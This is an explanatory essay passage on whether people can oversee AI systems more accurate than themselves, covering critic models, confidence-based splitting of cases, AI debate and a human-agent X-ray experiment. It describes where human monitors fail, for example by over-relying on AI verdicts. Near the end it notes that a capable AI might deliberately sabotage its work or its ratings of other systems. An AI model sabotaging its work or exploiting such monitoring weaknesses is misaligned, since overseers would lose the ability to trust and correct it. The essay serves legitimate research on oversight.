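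An organisation can also change which cases the monitor sees. The flight simulator experiment suggests that people stay more alert when a machine's reliability varies. A hospital can't reasonably make its software less reliable, but it can send radiologists mainly the scans on which the software is least certain, so that errors are more common in their queue. If software makes 50 errors in 10,000 scans and 30 of them are among the 1,000 least certain, a radiologist who checks only those 1,000 will find an error in up to 3% of them instead of 0.5%. The queue would still need a random sample of the other scans.

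## Whether people can monitor a machine that is better than they are

Even an alert, well-practised expert can worsen results by overruling a better machine, because the machine is usually right when the two disagree.

### The override problem

Suppose software is right on 95% of yes-or-no cases and an expert on 85%, and their errors are unrelated. In 10,000 cases they disagree on 1,850, and the software is right in 1,425 of those. The software alone makes 500 errors. An expert who overruled it every time they disagreed would correct 425 errors and add 1,425, for a total of 1,500. Overruling it in a random half of the disagreements would result in 1,000 errors.

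Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, have useful names for the two groups of disagreements. The opportunity is the share of cases in which the human is right and the model wrong, and the risk is the share in which the model is right and the human wrong. Here they are 4.25% and 14.25%. If the expert overrules the software in a share u of the opportunity cases and a share v of the risk cases, then:

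change in accuracy = u × opportunity − v × risk

To improve on the software, this expert must be about 3.4 times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right. That is demanding but not impossible. If u were 60% and v were 10%, errors would fall from 500 to about 388.

The problem is easier if someone can identify cases on which the expert is better. Suppose 1,000 of the scans are blurred, and the software reads 70% of those correctly and the expert 80%. The software makes 300 of its 500 errors on blurred scans. If the expert decides those scans and the software decides the rest, the total falls to 400, and the expert doesn't have to spot any of the software's mistakes. Learning-to-defer algorithms try to find such cases automatically. But the benefit lasts only as long as the expert's advantage. If a new version of the software read 85% of blurred scans correctly, giving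 them to the expert would add 50 errors.

### Machines that point out flaws

A machine might also help people judge better. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries of short texts. They reasoned that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws. In deliberately misleading summaries, they also found the intended flaw 50% more often.

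Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to fault. But the models' ability to explain flaws showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability to detect them. A model might therefore recognise a bad answer without being able to show a person why it is bad.

Two years later, OpenAI tested a critic on computer code. In the test, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The critic caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though those reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The critic also raised far more false objections, reporting bugs that did not exist or faults that were trivial.

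Some contractors started from the critic's comments, deleted those they disagreed with and added their own. Their reviews were about as thorough as the critic's and contained fewer false objections, though still more than reviews by people alone. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false objections, not by finding bugs the critic had missed.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without the critic, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to. About three-quarters of its objections did not reveal a serious problem.

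### Splitting cases by the AI's confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people machine help and also divided the cases between people and the machine. They asked people recruited online to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. More careful human raters had already established the right answers.

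An AI rater judged the same sentences. It broke each one into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those 280 sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with about 30 fewer errors than the AI made alone. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

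They then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's output. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than without assistance |
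| The same, plus the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than without assistance |
| Opposing AI arguments for "accurate" and "inaccurate" | No clear change | No clear change |

Quotations were the only form of help that made raters more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained more when it was right but relied on it too much when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Quotations alone probably worked better because a quotation from a web page remains useful even if the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A hospital could similarly show a radiologist the relevant earlier scan instead of the software's diagnosis.

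In a further round, a majority vote of raters who saw the quotations was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, better than the AI alone or people alone. But people who had taken part before could join this round, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Later results make that more plausible. In a third wave, individual raters from the same pool had more practice and were right 82.7% of the time without help. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Splitting the cases still helped, with overall accuracy of 90.3%. Jain and colleagues call the benefit of combining people and AI a "moving target", because the kind of help people need changes as they improve.

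### Broader tests in 2026

Jain also helped lead two studies of whether this approach works on other tasks. One, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than a majority vote of people recruited online. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Splitting the questions by confidence raised accuracy by 0.4 points, and the study was far too small to establish a gain of that size.

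Part of the difficulty was knowing when to ask a person, because on the deception questions the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy on low-confidence questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the AI's own accuracy. But the improvement was significant only on questions the AI already had right.

The researchers also had the AI divide questions into smaller parts and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. This did not work for detecting deception. When checking a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI might produce subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously.

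Shi and colleagues collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items related to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Only the group was right on 12.7% of the items (the opportunity), and only the model was right on 15.5% (the risk). Someone who always knew which answer to trust would therefore be right on 78.0%. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that were difficult for both people and AI, so the opportunity may be smaller in ordinary work.

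None of their methods came close to 78%. They tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and human assistance. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human group or the AI alone, whichever was better.

People with assistance were also less useful as monitors. Without help, the groups were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6% among groups that saw three possible answers from Sonnet. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, because the assisted groups did better on the items that Sonnet got right. The results were similar when the task was divided into parts with Gemini's help. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove that the assistance caused the difference. But they show why overall accuracy is a poor test of a monitor, because a person who merely copies a better machine becomes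 more accurate without correcting any of its errors.

Most of these raters were not specialists in the subjects they judged, and an expert might find more of the AI's errors. Results were more encouraging in legal review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant fails to respond. The assistant was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement they checked. People who used it caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. The assistant therefore helped people, but the study does not show that they improved on the assistant's own results.

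### Judging a debate between machines

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Proponents hope each side will expose the other's false claims, so the judge only has to follow the argument.

Jain and colleagues tried a very simple version, with one argument for each verdict and no replies. It avoided overreliance on the AI but did not improve accuracy. Raters had at least twice as much text to read as in any other condition and may have ignored it. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

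*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a better result. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Judges who were very confident afterwards were right more often. On related topics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment compared judges' answers with their earlier beliefs, so it does not show that debate works better than giving them good evidence. Judges were also still wrong in more than 40% of cases after a debate, so they cannot be the only safeguard for a dangerous decision.

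A weaker AI can be the judge instead. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies this as a way to produce training feedback. It cites 2025 research that compared oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger. Using a model as the judge also brings back the problem of correlated errors among models.

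### A scientist and AI agents at an X-ray facility

Most of these experiments asked people and machines to answer the same question. In Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, a scientist and several AI agents instead worked together for more than 50 hours over three sessions, using an X-ray beamline in New York to map how tiny particles pack together in thin films. A lead agent turned the scientist's goals into tasks for specialist agents, which operated the instrument, analysed images, chose where to measure next and produced live plots.

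The researchers kept every message and used AI models to trace who introduced each error, who caught it and who reported fixing it. Models from another company confirmed about four-fifths of these histories, and a human checker confirmed 18 of 21.

| | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that someone caught | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Introduced by the scientist | 5 | 9 | 7 |
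| Introduced by the lead agent | 53 | 73 | 64 |
| Introduced by specialist agents | 24 | 64 | 57 |
| Source unclear | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Specialist agents' errors that the scientist caught | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| Lead agent's errors that the scientist caught | 23% | 5% | 17% |
| All agents' errors that the scientist caught | 19% | 9% | 21% |

The agents caught most of their own and one another's errors, and 19 of the scientist's 21. They also made nearly all the fixes. The scientist reported only one in the three sessions, although many errors needed only a corrected statement.

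The scientist tended to catch errors that could be noticed only with scientific judgment or by looking at the results. In one case, the lead agent had confirmed that the minimum distance between measurements was set to 0.01 mm, but the scientist saw on a plot that the points were still 0.05 mm apart. A specialist agent then corrected the program. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, and that the software had assigned directions to patterns with no valid peak.

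Agents more often found problems by reading code, logs and files. They caught the scientist giving the wrong data folder, entering a value off by a factor of ten, and saying no data existed when files were already on disk. An agent also used a calibration measurement to show that the scientist's figure for the distance to the detector was inaccurate.

The percentages are shares of the errors that someone caught, not detection rates, because an error that everyone missed would not appear in the table. The study covers only three experiments, with one scientist, one facility and one agent system. The rise from 12% to 26% reflects eight catches out of 64 errors in the second session and 15 out of 57 in the third, and the two sessions had different aims. The study had no comparison session without a scientist, so it cannot show how much worse the results would have been.

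### Will people keep a useful role?

On an optimistic reading, people can still monitor a better machine if they have evidence it lacks. The scientist did not need to write better code than the agents to see that the measurements were in the wrong places. People can also keep physical control. At the X-ray facility, the scientist could disconnect the agents from the instrument at any time by closing one program.

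Jain and colleagues add two reasons for people to monitor AI that do not depend on people being more accurate in general. One is that people decide what they want, so they are right by definition about their own preferences. The other is that a highly capable AI might deliberately sabotage its work or its ratings of other systems. People can do this too, but organisations have much more experience of guarding against human sabotage.

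On a pessimistic reading, most of these advantages are temporary. An organisation can give the machine the evidence that only people used to have. In the X-ray study, an analysis agent inspected an image and located an unexpected peak after the scientist pointed out that something looked odd. As machines improve, people may also judge fewer cases better than the machine does, and they may be unable to tell which ones. Eventually, human review of individual decisions might add more errors than it removes, leaving people only to audit outcomes.

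The experiments fit the pessimistic view better when the person and the machine judge the same text or image. Splitting the work by confidence clearly helped on one fact-checking task but hardly at all in the broader tests. The optimistic view is stronger where people can check the physical world, though the X-ray study is too small to show how long that advantage will last.

People's authority to set goals seems more durable, but it may not require them to monitor each decision. A hospital committee can decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed bleed, and the software can apply that choice to every scan.

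Auditing outcomes also requires learning the right answer. Biopsies and cancer registries can eventually show whether software missed a tumour, even if no radiologist could have seen it. Moral questions may have no such test. Jain and colleagues warn that even on factual tasks, reliable answers from experts will become harder to get once AI judges as well as they do.
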